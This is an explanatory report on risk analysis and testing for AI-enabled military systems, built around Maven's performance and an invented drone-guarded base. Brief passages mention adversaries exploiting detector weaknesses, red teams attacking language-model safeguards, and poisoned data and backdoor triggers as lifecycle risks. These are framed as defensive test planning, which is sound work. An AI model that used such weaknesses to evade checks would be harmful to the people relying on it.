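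A 60 per cent rate for identifying tanks also does not account for false alarms. According to The Economist's review, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. At that rate, it would make 1,000 over an area of 100 square kilometres. Analysts' ability to handle that many would depend on how many real targets there are to find among them and how long a detection takes to dismiss, and neither figure is public.

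The main argument for using Maven is speed. Once, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A model that is less accurate than a person can still be valuable if it directs the person's attention to the right part of the picture. American forces used Maven in Ukraine largely this way, with people reviewing its detections. For that use, the relevant comparison would be between analysts with and without the software, in both clear weather and snow. The 2024 figures compare people against the model working alone.

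Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. Washington had also loosened its rules for strikes in part of the country shortly before, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The public data therefore cannot show whether the rise came from the new rules, the software, both or something else.

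## From mission to risk to mitigation

Bloomberg reported that Maven was around 30 per cent accurate on a snowy day, which matters more in some missions than in others. An analyst who counts an opponent's tanks over a month can wait for the snow to stop and count again, but a base that relies on the same model to warn it of approaching vehicles needs the warning while it is still snowing. In mission-based risk analysis, risk analysts therefore start with what a mission must achieve, identify the failures that would endanger it, and use those failures to choose mitigations and tests.

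American testers developed most of the method for weapons and software, and later for cybersecurity, before they had AI models to test.

### Where the method came from

In 2008 the US Army Evaluation Center designed a procedure called mission-based test and evaluation, and by early 2009 it had 15 pilot projects under way. *Mission-Based T&E Tutorial* (Wilcox, 2009) explains that senior officials had asked testers to show how a system's strengths and weaknesses affect what a unit can do. Testers might report that a radio reached 18 kilometres instead of 20, but a commander needs to know which tasks the shorter range would disrupt.

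The Army's procedure has 19 steps. Testers collect the programme's documents, take four steps to describe the mission and its tasks, and take two more to list the system's components and their attributes. They then link each attribute to the tasks that depend on it. Seven steps go into designing the tests, three into collecting and evaluating the data, and one into the report. Some tasks, such as evading a missile or putting out an engine fire, are conditional, meaning that a crew does them only when something forces it to. Planners can easily forget conditional tasks, which often arise when the system is already in poor condition.

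In a 2010 briefing in the archive of NDIA, an American defence industry association, the Army assessed its own procedure and reported that the links helped evaluators explain how technical performance affected a unit's capabilities.

New software versions can arrive faster than testers can run full operational tests. DOT&E (2003) told test agencies to assess the risk of each new increment and decide how much testing would reduce it to an acceptable level. For increments of insignificant to moderate risk, DOT&E could leave both the testing and the fielding decision to the service concerned. Its guidelines for information and business systems (DOT&E, 2010) required the lead test agency to document, for each capability, the degree of risk and the possible effect on the mission. In *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, risk analysis still determines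 when a programme can do without a dedicated operational test. Testers face the same decision about how much to test with each new version of a model that developers retrain every few weeks.

Scanning tools gave cybersecurity teams more findings than they could use, without showing which vulnerabilities could make a mission fail. According to a webinar notice on BrightTALK, this led to the Cyber Table Top in 2014, an exercise that brings together a system's developers, maintainers and users with a red team, which thinks like an attacker. The Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes it as similar to a wargame. Participants work through how a cyber attack would affect the system's ability to carry out its missions. According to slides published by NDIA (2021), by 2021 the Pentagon required mission-based assessments of cyber risk and regarded them as essential for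 deciding what to test. A briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, gives the aim as keeping the mission going even if an attacker has compromised the system.

*MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reconnaissance drone. The method starts with a meeting of commanders, operators and attack specialists, who name the outcomes they could not accept. Analysts then model the mission's requirements, the functions that meet them and the components that perform those functions. They look up known weaknesses in the components in public databases. They can then trace each weakness up to the requirement it threatens and set aside any component with no path to a requirement. In the worst case, every component has such a path and the analysis saves no work.

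### The procedure at an invented base

The example below, whose details and numbers are all invented, shows the full sequence of steps these methods share. A drone circles above the road to a small base, and its onboard AI detector warns the guards of approaching vehicles.

Analysts start by stating the mission and how they will measure success. Here, the guards need at least five minutes' warning of any vehicle. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in that time, so the detector has to find it at least five kilometres away.

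Next they break the mission into tasks and mark the ones that depend on the model. The tasks are watching the road, detecting a vehicle, judging whether it is a threat, alerting the guards and closing the gate. Detection depends entirely on the model. A person judges the threat, but looks only at vehicles the model has detected. Closing the gate does not involve the model.

For each task that depends on the system, the analysts then ask what would happen if one quality attribute fell.

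| Quality that falls | Task it harms | Effect at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness in haze | Detecting a vehicle | The model misses a truck, and the guards first see it at the gate |
| Precision, the share of alarms that are right | Judging the threat | After 20 false alarms in one night, the guards stop checking |
| Response time | Alerting the guards | The alarm comes two minutes late, and the truck is two kilometres closer |
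| Reliability | Watching the road | The camera restarts, and nobody sees the road for ten minutes |
| Security | Alerting the guards | An intruder in the network blocks the alarm |

The analysts now estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. For missed vehicles, they have records of 50 approaches and a miss rate for each condition.

| Condition | Approaches | Miss rate | Expected misses | Share of all misses |
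|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 35 | 5% | 1.75 | 30% |
| Haze by day | 10 | 20% | 2.00 | 35% |
| Haze at night | 5 | 40% | 2.00 | 35% |
| All | 50 | 11.5% | 5.75 | 100% |

Only a tenth of the vehicles come on hazy nights, but they account for about a third of the misses. The other two conditions each account for about as many, so the base has little reason, based on this table, to treat hazy nights as special.

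### When an adversary chooses the conditions

The table assumes that drivers don't time their approach to the weather. That is true of farmers and supply trucks, but an attacker who has watched the base may wait for a hazy night. If all 50 approaches came on hazy nights, the detector would miss 20 of them.

As with the earlier detection rates for clear air, haze and snow, the overall miss rate for ordinary traffic is an average weighted by how often each condition occurs. An adversary who knows the miss rates puts all the weight on the worst condition, so

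expected misses = number of approaches × highest miss rate.

When the ranking no longer counts how often the condition occurs, a hazard that seemed no worse than the others comes first. The consequences also support this ranking. Missing a farm truck does the base no harm, but missing a truck full of explosives could kill many people, and its driver has a reason to come at night.

A real adversary would fall somewhere between these cases. He may not know when the detector is weak, and he may have a deadline that comes before the next haze. If a quarter of the approaches came from people who could wait for haze, and the rest came regardless of the weather, the detector would miss 0.75 × 5.75 + 0.25 × 20, or about 9 of the 50.

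The choice of mitigation depends on the ranking. The base could have the model retrained for one condition, or put a ground radar beside the road and run it on hazy nights.

| Mitigation | Misses with ordinary traffic | Misses if an adversary always chooses haze at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.75 | 20 |
| Retraining that halves misses in clear air | 4.88 | 20 |
| Retraining that halves misses in haze by day | 4.75 | 20 |
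| A radar that catches half of what the camera misses in haze at night | 4.75 | 10 |

The radar is no better than retraining for daytime haze when traffic is ordinary, but it is the only one of the three options that helps against the adversary. Buying a better radar would not help much more. A radar that caught three-quarters of what the camera missed would cut the night-time miss rate to 10 per cent, but the adversary could then come in daytime haze, where the detector would still miss 20 per cent, or 10 attempts in 50. After buying the first radar, the base should spend its money on improving detection in daytime haze.

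The radar also must not fail at the same times as the camera. A second camera that works in the same kind of light might miss most of the same trucks. Some mitigations need no equipment. The commander could leave hazy nights out of the detector's operating envelope and post a patrol five kilometres down the road whenever the forecast is bad.

Testers then concentrate on whatever is still uncertain. Under the Army's rule that reliability trials should follow the mission profile, only 5 of 50 trial approaches would take place in haze at night. If the true miss rate in those conditions is 40 per cent, testers have a 34 per cent chance of seeing one miss or none, and would then estimate the rate at 20 per cent or lower. With 30 trials in haze at night, the chance of an estimate that low falls to about 2 per cent. Testers can still use the same weighted average to calculate the overall miss rate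 for ordinary traffic.

Finally, someone has to accept the risk that remains. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes the Army's eight-element system safety process, which begins with documenting the approach and identifying hazards and ends with accepting the risk, documenting the acceptance and managing the risk for the rest of the system's life. According to *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, commanders with legal advisers weigh both "risk to mission" and "risk to force" before deployment. At the base, the commander might accept in writing that one truck in five may arrive without warning in haze, and commit to reviewing this after the winter. Kapusta and colleagues would tie that statement to its evidence in an assurance case, which a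 later section covers.

### Hazards that occur when nothing has broken

The failures in the example came from a list of quality attributes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to find failures. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from the view that accidents come from inadequate control of a system, which can happen even when every part works.

An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure: who or what controls each process, with which actions, and on the basis of what feedback. For each control action, the team looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. At the base, one control action is the alarm:

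- The detector gives no alarm although a truck is approaching.
- It gives an alarm when the road is empty.
- It gives the alarm when the truck has already reached the gate.
- It ends the alarm too soon, for example because trees hide the truck for a moment.

In the last step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the designers made the drone follow the first vehicle it finds. The crew watches that vehicle all the way to the gate while a second one comes up the road behind the drone. A search for broken parts would miss this scenario because no part has failed.

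The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre for American space programmes, tried STPA on one of its own AI systems. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes the language-processing system, which reads managers' weekly reports about their customers. One model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares these paragraphs across customers and, when two are at least 65 per cent similar, passes them to a person as a possible risk to the whole enterprise.

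The team listed four losses and eight hazards, and drew 13 control structures. From these it wrote 69 loss scenarios that involved unsafe control actions and 86 that did not, and it proposed over 100 mitigations. Many of the mitigations had little to do with the models. One hazard was that managers would leave bad news out of their reports, so that even a perfect model would find nothing, and the team proposed giving managers clearer guidance. Other mitigations included peer reviews, staff training and a maintenance budget. Those aimed at the AI included choosing suitable training data, requiring false positives to be within a set limit before tuning could end, and monitoring the model's inputs for drift.

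Crombie and Byrne's list of more than 100 mitigations is evidence of a thorough search, but they did not measure whether the mitigations prevented any failures. Few programmes would have the resources to carry out all of them, and STPA does not rank its findings, so a team still needs a way to choose. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, adds a ranking step that uses an adapted risk matrix.

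Mutuel, who works in the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, reports that STPA revealed missing interfaces in plans for a future family of Army aircraft and produced test cases that covered several disciplines. She finds it useful for identifying hazards that arise from doctrine, training or the interaction of systems, which separate hardware, software and cybersecurity teams can each overlook. But she calls such analyses "not a complete solution" for AI systems whose uses are flexible and uncertain.

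### Connecting AI risks to tests

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) applies STPA to a fictional assistant for intelligence analysts, built on a language model that retrieves documents before it answers. Charnetzki and Pomales did the work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for the Pentagon's developmental test office. They reduced the hazards to six scenarios. AI specialists rated how likely each scenario was on technical grounds, and users rated how much it would harm the mission.

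| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Proposed test with the complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor answer goes unnoticed | High | High | Users try to detect poor answers |
| A malicious user obtains harmful content | High | Moderate | A red team attacks the safeguards |
| The user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | Users try to override the system or switch to a fallback |
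| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Testers compare users' trust with performance |
| Someone uses the system for a forbidden purpose | Low | Moderate | A red team attacks the safeguards |
| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | None; a red team tests the model and its document search without the users |

A malicious user and an unnoticed poor answer rank equally on technical risk alone. Including the users' ratings gives the two different ranks and moves the inability to correct an answer up the list. The ratings are for an invented case and would differ in a real programme. A public chatbot, for instance, would have many more malicious users.

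The same two researchers worked on a checklist that changes the test plan according to what developers have already done. One item, in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), is whether the programme has defined the limits of its hardware. If it has, testers check performance up to those limits; otherwise, they run the hardware until it fails. For the drone, that might mean finding the temperature at which the processor starts to skip frames.

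Virginia Tech's TRAITES framework starts from the AI instead of the mission. Its two aims, set out by Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, are to list the risks that AI brings into a system and to find test methods and measures that reduce them. The framework sorts the risks by when they enter the system, from data collection through training to deployment. For example, poisoned data is a risk at the start, and an attacker's backdoor trigger is a risk after fielding. Which risks apply also depends on the kind of problem, the learning algorithm and the model's links with people and other equipment.

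TRAITES has testers work upward through four levels. They keep the established tests for the older parts of the system, then test the components that learn from data, then test how these components work with people and other equipment, and finally set the test schedule. A system that never changes may need only one test, at the end of development. If developers update a system at intervals, they need to test it at least as often. If they retrain a model every night but test it once a week, six of every seven versions go into use untested. A system that learns continuously needs near-continuous testing, and since nobody can check every input, its operators have to decide in advance what change in behaviour will trigger a test.

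Lanus and colleagues also ask when testing is the wrong method. A base does not need 50 trial approaches to learn that a camera without a heater will ice over. Their presentation recommends the framework without reporting a trial of it, and its list of AI risks does not show which ones matter to a given mission. The Army's 2009 procedure does connect every attribute to a task, but it has no separate step for risks such as poisoned training data, so a team testing an AI-enabled system could reasonably use both.

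### Calculating the effect on a mission

The methods so far rely on people to judge how a failure would spread through a mission. SURVICE's *Application of the Missions and Means Framework* describes an older way for Army analysts to trace this. Damage or wear changes a component's state, which changes what the system can do, and this determines whether the crew can carry out the next task. iMIA, a research model from 2026, turns a similar chain into probabilities.

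*iMIA*, by Yoon, Thukkaraju and colleagues from Virginia Tech, George Mason University and South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, models a mission as a graph. Assets provide services, services support tasks, and tasks support the mission. If a computer goes down, the graph shows how much less likely each connected task is to succeed. If the mission fails, the graph also shows which parts probably failed.

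To allow for thin evidence, they use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, so that b + d + u = 1. After r successes and s failures, one common rule gives

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The estimated probability of success is b + a × u, where a is the probability the analyst assumed before seeing any evidence. Suppose the base's detector finds three of five trucks in haze at night, and the analyst started from a = 0.5. Then b is 0.43, d and u are each 0.29, and the estimated detection rate is 57 per cent. If the detector finds 30 of 50, the estimate rises only to 60 per cent, but u falls to 0.04. A commander can see from u that the first estimate rests on very little evidence.

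Yoon and colleagues also modelled an attacker and a defender who each have an incomplete and partly mistaken picture of the other. They tested everything in a simulation in which roadside computers trained a traffic-sign classifier on images from passing cars. A mission succeeded if the classifier was accurate enough and the services arrived on time often enough. The paper reports that strengthening the parts most closely tied to mission failure reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by 16 per cent and improved time between failures by 20 per cent, timely service by 11 per cent and classification accuracy by 14 per cent.

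These gains are hard to carry over to a military mission. The defender did best against an attacker who chose his actions at random, the opposite of what the base faces. Predictions of mission success were most accurate when experts supplied starting assumptions that matched the truth in the simulation. Without that help, the model did about as well as the standard method for such graphs, an ordinary Bayesian network, did with starting assumptions. Yoon and colleagues did not compare iMIA directly with earlier mission-impact frameworks, because those differ in scope and data and have no public code. The simulation does show that the calculation is feasible for a graph of 156 nodes.

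### The case against risk matrices

Most programmes rank risks with a risk matrix, which is much simpler than iMIA. It is a table with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The Cyber Table Top produces one, and American military safety standards have used them for decades.

Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. It can give the same rating to very different risks and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also found that when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice.

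For example, suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as high, and risk is likelihood × severity. A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.10 has one high value, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk is only 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.40 and likelihood 0.35 has no high value, so the matrix rates it low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large. Among hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as these do, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low.

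*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks would probably get the highest frequency rating, but the larger one counts as more severe, so it is rated a high risk and the smaller one a medium risk. Yet the smaller leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, about five times as much as the other. In computer security, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) found that scenarios with the same score could differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

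AI detectors are likely to produce the pattern Cox warned about. Developers have the most training images for common conditions and the fewest for rare ones, so the miss rate tends to be highest in the rarest conditions. At the invented base, the miss rate rises from 5 per cent in the condition that accounts for 70 per cent of approaches to 40 per cent in the one that accounts for 10 per cent.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked Cox's argument against real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation, −0.81, as his argument requires. The matrix's low category held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but none of the 12 infections were in the wrong order between low and medium. The researchers found a reversal only after generating extra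 data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions without driving them. The data contained no infections in the high-risk categories, so the study was a limited test of the cases that matter most.

Defenders of matrices accept much of the criticism. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, agrees that matrices can mislead when users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) responds more practically, using a rainfall forecast as an example. It gives forecasters a way to score their warnings against what later happened, so that poor ratings show up in the record. A base could score its risk ratings the same way at the end of each season if it kept count of the trucks it missed.

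A correct ranking can still lead to bad spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that working down a priority list can fail when the benefits of different measures are correlated. Suppose the base ranks a radar and a buried ground sensor first and second because each would catch half of the trucks that the camera misses on hazy nights. If they catch the same trucks, the second purchase adds nothing, and the money would have been better spent on daytime haze. The base therefore needs to compare sets of mitigations. With only three conditions and a handful of options, its staff can do this directly from the miss rates and keep the matrix for hazards that nobody can quantify.

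### Missing numbers and missing hazards

The numbers are often missing too, because a new model has no history of failures. A short test provides limited evidence: by the zero-failure formula, five detections in five trials leave open a miss rate of up to 27 per cent at 80 per cent confidence. A CSIAC webinar describes a way to judge reliability before such data exist. Evaluators review what the developer has planned and completed in areas of sound engineering practice, and treat gaps as signs of risk. This can show them where to look first, but a careful developer can still produce a model that fails in haze.

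Rough numbers may be enough for a decision. Suppose the base knows only that the detector's miss rate on hazy nights is between 25 and 60 per cent. If an adversary chose those nights, the detector would miss about 12 to 30 of 50 trucks. If he chose daytime haze, it would miss only 10, so hazy nights are the first priority even at the low end of the range. The commander needs a better estimate only if it could change what he does, for example if he would close the road at a miss rate of 50 per cent but not at 30.

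Calculating risk doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has listed. Charnetzki and Pomales found that even experts had great difficulty producing a reasonably complete list from scratch, so they built a general model of how hazards arise in such systems. Cyber Table Tops address the problem by bringing together people who know the technology and people who know the mission, a benefit that DTE&A's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* emphasises. Mutuel likewise wants everyone with a stake in the system to take part, including maintainers and instructors.

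The danger of a ready-made list is that a team may stop when it reaches the end. At the base, the team might go through every item and never learn that the drone lands to refuel at the same time each night, because the technicians who refuel it were not at the meeting. Realistic trials, like the one that exposed the Javelin's faulty wiring harness, can catch some of what the lists omit. A week of flights over the base's road, with drivers free to choose when to drive, would probably reveal the refuelling gap.

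## Turning required qualities into tests

At the invented base, the risk analysis ranked hazy nights first because an attacker could wait for one. A requirement that the detector be robust in haze is too vague to test. Testers need to know how thick the haze is, what the detector should do in it, and how many misses the commander will accept.

Developers of AI models have often skipped these questions and reported a single accuracy score. In *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* (2019), researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Pentagon-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that five qualities would decide whether AI systems succeed in the public sector: security, privacy, sustainability, explainability and "data centricity", which means designing software around the way its data behave. They wanted developers to specify each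 quality on a practical scale of measurement. Their examples came from medical software, and they proposed no tests.

### Quality attribute scenarios

Software architects already used quality attribute scenarios to make such requirements testable. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024) applied the method to AI models in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*. A scenario has six parts, shown in the table for the base's drone.

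| Part | What it describes | The drone in haze |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | The event or condition that the system meets | A vehicle drives towards the base through haze, with visibility between 4 and 8 kilometres |
| Source | Where the stimulus comes from | The drone's night camera |
| Environment | The circumstances at the time | A routine night patrol, with the model running on the drone's own processor |
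| Artifact | The part under test | The detector, including the software that prepares its images |
| Response | What should happen | The detector raises an alarm before the vehicle is within five kilometres of the gate |
| Measure | How testers judge the response | Alarms for at least 80 per cent of vehicles, shown with 80 per cent confidence, and no more than five false alarms a night |

The 80 per cent comes from the commander, who was willing to accept one missed truck in five in haze.

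Each part of the scenario then determines part of the test. The stimulus and source determine which data the testers need, in this case night images from the drone's camera with a record of the visibility. Daytime photographs with a grey filter would not be an adequate substitute. The response and measure determine what the testers record and what counts as a pass. The environment determines the conditions they reproduce, so a run on a fast computer at headquarters would not count.

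Brower-Sinning and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. One scenario requires the app to recognise flowers in slightly blurred photographs as often as in sharp ones. The testers make three blurred copies of the test set, ranging from minimal to maximum blur, and use a standard statistical test to compare the results. Another scenario limits the model to 30 per cent of the processor and 512 megabytes of memory on the cheap devices that the garden lends to visitors.

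The blur scenario has a weakness that a military tester should avoid. If the model passes whenever the statistical test finds no significant difference, a small test set makes passing easier. Suppose a model recognises 19 of 20 sharp images and 16 of 20 blurred ones. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if blur made no difference, is about 0.16, which is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the model passes. If it recognises 190 of 200 sharp images and 160 of 200 blurred ones, the rates are the same, but the p-value is far below 0.05 and the model fails. A minimum detection rate with a stated confidence level, as in the drone scenario, removes this incentive to test less.

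SEI built the method into MLTE (ML Test and Evaluation), a free tool and process that model developers use to negotiate requirements with the people who will use the model, record those requirements, and run and store the tests. It includes a catalogue of reusable test code. Several teams adopted MLTE at an organisation that makes mostly image-recognition and prediction models for systems in the field. Many of the organisation's models had been failing during integration, testing and operations. According to Brower-Sinning and colleagues, the teams found more requirements with MLTE and caught failures in testing that would otherwise have appeared in use. This feedback is encouraging, but the tool's developers collected it themselves and did not publish failure counts from before and after the teams adopted MLTE.

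### Choosing which qualities to test

A team needs a list of qualities before it can write scenarios. The international standards for software and AI offer long lists, but they mix qualities of a whole system with qualities of a model. For example, they include co-existence, a product's ability to share computers and other resources without harming other products. A model developer can't test co-existence alone, but can test how much memory the model uses.

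Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, set out to separate the two. They took 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, one from the travel company Booking.com, and wrote each on a card. They sorted the cards and merged duplicates, which left 80 groups. Four team members, two from software engineering and two from data science, then judged whether a developer could test each group on the model and its data-processing software alone. They agreed only moderately at first, so they discussed every disagreement. Forty-four groups passed, and the researchers merged and redefined these to get 30 attributes in seven categories.

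The category closest to operational degradation is "continued operation", which includes reliability, robustness, resilience, response time, use of resources, and ease of deployment. Robustness is defined as correct performance under *specified* faults or conditions, so a developer's claim that a model is robust does not meet the definition unless the developer names those faults or conditions.

The team also surveyed practitioners in August and September 2025 and received 22 complete responses. The respondents gave 128 answers when asked which properties they test or should test. About 19 per cent of these answers concerned accuracy and related measures, while inference quality, latency and bias each accounted for about 6 per cent. Respondents rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important of the 30 attributes.

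The respondents rated resistance, a component's ability to guard against malicious use, as the hardest attribute to test. Resilience came next, followed by societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. Resource use, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility and response time were the easiest. The difficulty of testing resistance and resilience matters to defence buyers because an opponent will try to exploit weaknesses in both. A team under time pressure could easily report at length on memory and response time but barely cover resistance or resilience.

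All 22 respondents agreed that considering quality attributes helps find more problems earlier. But this was their opinion rather than a count of problems, and they were invited from a few organisations. More than half had at most a reading knowledge of quality attributes. The difficulty ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to what practitioners expect to struggle with, but not to how much each test would cost.

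### Levels of testing

The same quality may need tests at several levels. In the MITRE briefing *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) assess data, model, integrated system and users in sequence. The table applies this sequence to the base.

| Level | What testers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check that the images include hazy nights and have correct labels | A model that learns misleading features from good data |
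| Model | Run the model on labelled images and count misses and false alarms | A drone processor that skips frames, or camera software that resizes images |
| Integrated system | Fly the drone and time the alarm from the camera to the guards' screen | Guards who ignore alarms after a night of false ones |
| Operation with users | Send vehicles unannounced while ordinary guards work their shifts | Rare conditions, and often the cause of a failure |

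Trials become more realistic further down the table, but they cost more, so testers can run fewer of them. A model can process 10,000 stored images in an afternoon, while testers at the base might run five night approaches in the same time. If the guards react too late to one, the testers may need to return to the earlier levels to learn why.

Some faults exist only between components. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment on a six-part system in which a language model retrieves documents and uses software tools. The researchers injected 23 kinds of fault, running each 100 times with each protective measure and 100 times without it. In one scenario, they silently replaced the model that turns text into searchable numbers, so that the stored documents and new queries no longer matched. Testing each part alone would not reveal this mismatch. In another scenario, they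 added delays in steps of 200 milliseconds until components began to time out. They recorded how many components each failure reached and how long it took to detect.

Errors can also spread from one part to another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes a study by Pan and colleagues (2024), who injected errors into the object-detection and positioning modules of a simulated vehicle. They modelled the error rate of each module as

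error rate = the module's own rate + the extra rate triggered by earlier errors in other modules.

Testing the modules separately can estimate only each module's own rates. For the drone, a position error might point the camera beside the road, and the detector would then miss a truck it would have found in the centre of the picture.

Pomales and colleagues also point out that testers may lack access to a model's internals, and that fully retesting after every update may be too expensive. They recommend diagrams of the whole system that show what enters and leaves each AI component, so that testers can automate the checks most likely to be affected by a change. They had not yet measured how much these diagrams help testers.

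### Simulating poor images

Testers cannot control when real haze appears or how thick it is. They can instead degrade clear images by computer, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did with 15 kinds of corruption.

The Pentagon supports this through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) described JATIC's aim as a set of testing programs that work together and support many kinds of model. Kitware, which develops two of the tools, explains in *CDAO JATIC* that separate defence programmes had been building their own tools, with little guarantee that these tools were mature or compatible.

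Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) produces realistic changes to images, partly by modelling the sensor. Its documentation, *JATIC Interoperability*, explains how to combine it with MAITE, a standard interface for evaluating a model over a range of test conditions. Kitware's XAITK makes heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced a model's answer. If the map for a correctly detected truck highlights the road instead of the truck, the model may fail on a different road.

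A common formula for simulating haze shows what such tools have to get right. For each pixel,

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and I is the resulting brightness. The share of light that gets through, t, falls as the distance d and the haze density β increase. β is about 3.9 divided by the visibility.

Suppose visibility is 8 kilometres and the camera is 3 kilometres from a truck. Then t = e^(−0.49 × 3), or 0.23. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, let the truck be 60, the road 120 and the haze 200. The formula gives 168 for the truck and 182 for the road, so the difference between them shrinks from 60 to about 14.

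Camera noise makes the real image harder than this suggests. Suppose noise typically shifts each pixel by 5 units. In clear air, the truck differs from the road by 60 units, or 12 times the noise. In real haze, the difference falls to 14 units but the noise stays at about 5, so the ratio is below 3. If a developer applies the formula to a recorded photograph, however, it also multiplies the photograph's noise by 0.23, and the ratio remains 12. The result looks hazy to a person, but the model still has nearly all the information in the original. A simulation with a sensor model can avoid this problem by adding the noise after the haze. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes NRTK's methods as built on sensor models, but the base would still have to check that the settings match its own camera.

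The formula also assumes that the haze has one brightness, so it works better by day than at night, when headlights and gate lamps each produce their own glow. The simplest simulation is therefore least convincing for night conditions, which are the base's main concern.

### Does simulated damage predict real losses?

Simulated haze differs from real haze, so a model may do well on damaged copies of photographs and still fail outdoors. This is a fair objection to the whole method, and two large studies of ordinary photographs give different answers to it.

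Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to simulated damage often gave little or no robustness to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs, objects in unusual positions and successive frames of video.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) made a closer comparison, between simulated blur and 1,000 photographs that came out blurry. Training methods that improved models' performance on simulated blur also improved it on real blur.

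These results suggest that simulated blur can predict the effect of real blur but not the effect of moving to a new country. This supports using simulated haze to compare two versions of the base's detector, if the simulated haze resembles the haze in its camera's images. It gives much less support for claiming that a detector that finds 80 per cent of vehicles in simulated haze will find 80 per cent over the road. Neither study used military drone images.

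The base can make its own comparison by having its crew record approaches over the same road, with the same vehicles, on a few hazy nights and on clear nights. Testers then add simulated haze of the measured density to the clear recordings and compare detection rates in simulated and real haze. If the model detects 75 per cent of the vehicles in simulated haze and 60 per cent in real haze, the simulation is too easy to use for deciding whether the model passes. It may still be useful for choosing between models, provided that models that do better in the simulation also do better in flight.

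### Finding gaps in a data set

Before degrading any images, testers can check which conditions the existing data contain. The pairwise designs that reduced 729 drone tests to 12 suggest a measure for this, combinatorial coverage:

coverage = combinations of conditions present in the data / combinations possible.

Suppose the base labels its images by light (day or night), air (clear, haze or snow) and vehicle (car, truck or motorcycle). There are 2 × 3 pairings of light with air, 2 × 3 of light with vehicle, and 3 × 3 of air with vehicle, for a total of 21. If a training set of 50,000 images has no night images in haze or snow and no motorcycles in haze or snow, it contains 17 of the 21 pairings, so its coverage is 81 per cent. Adding another 50,000 clear daytime images would double the size of the set but leave its coverage at 81 per cent.

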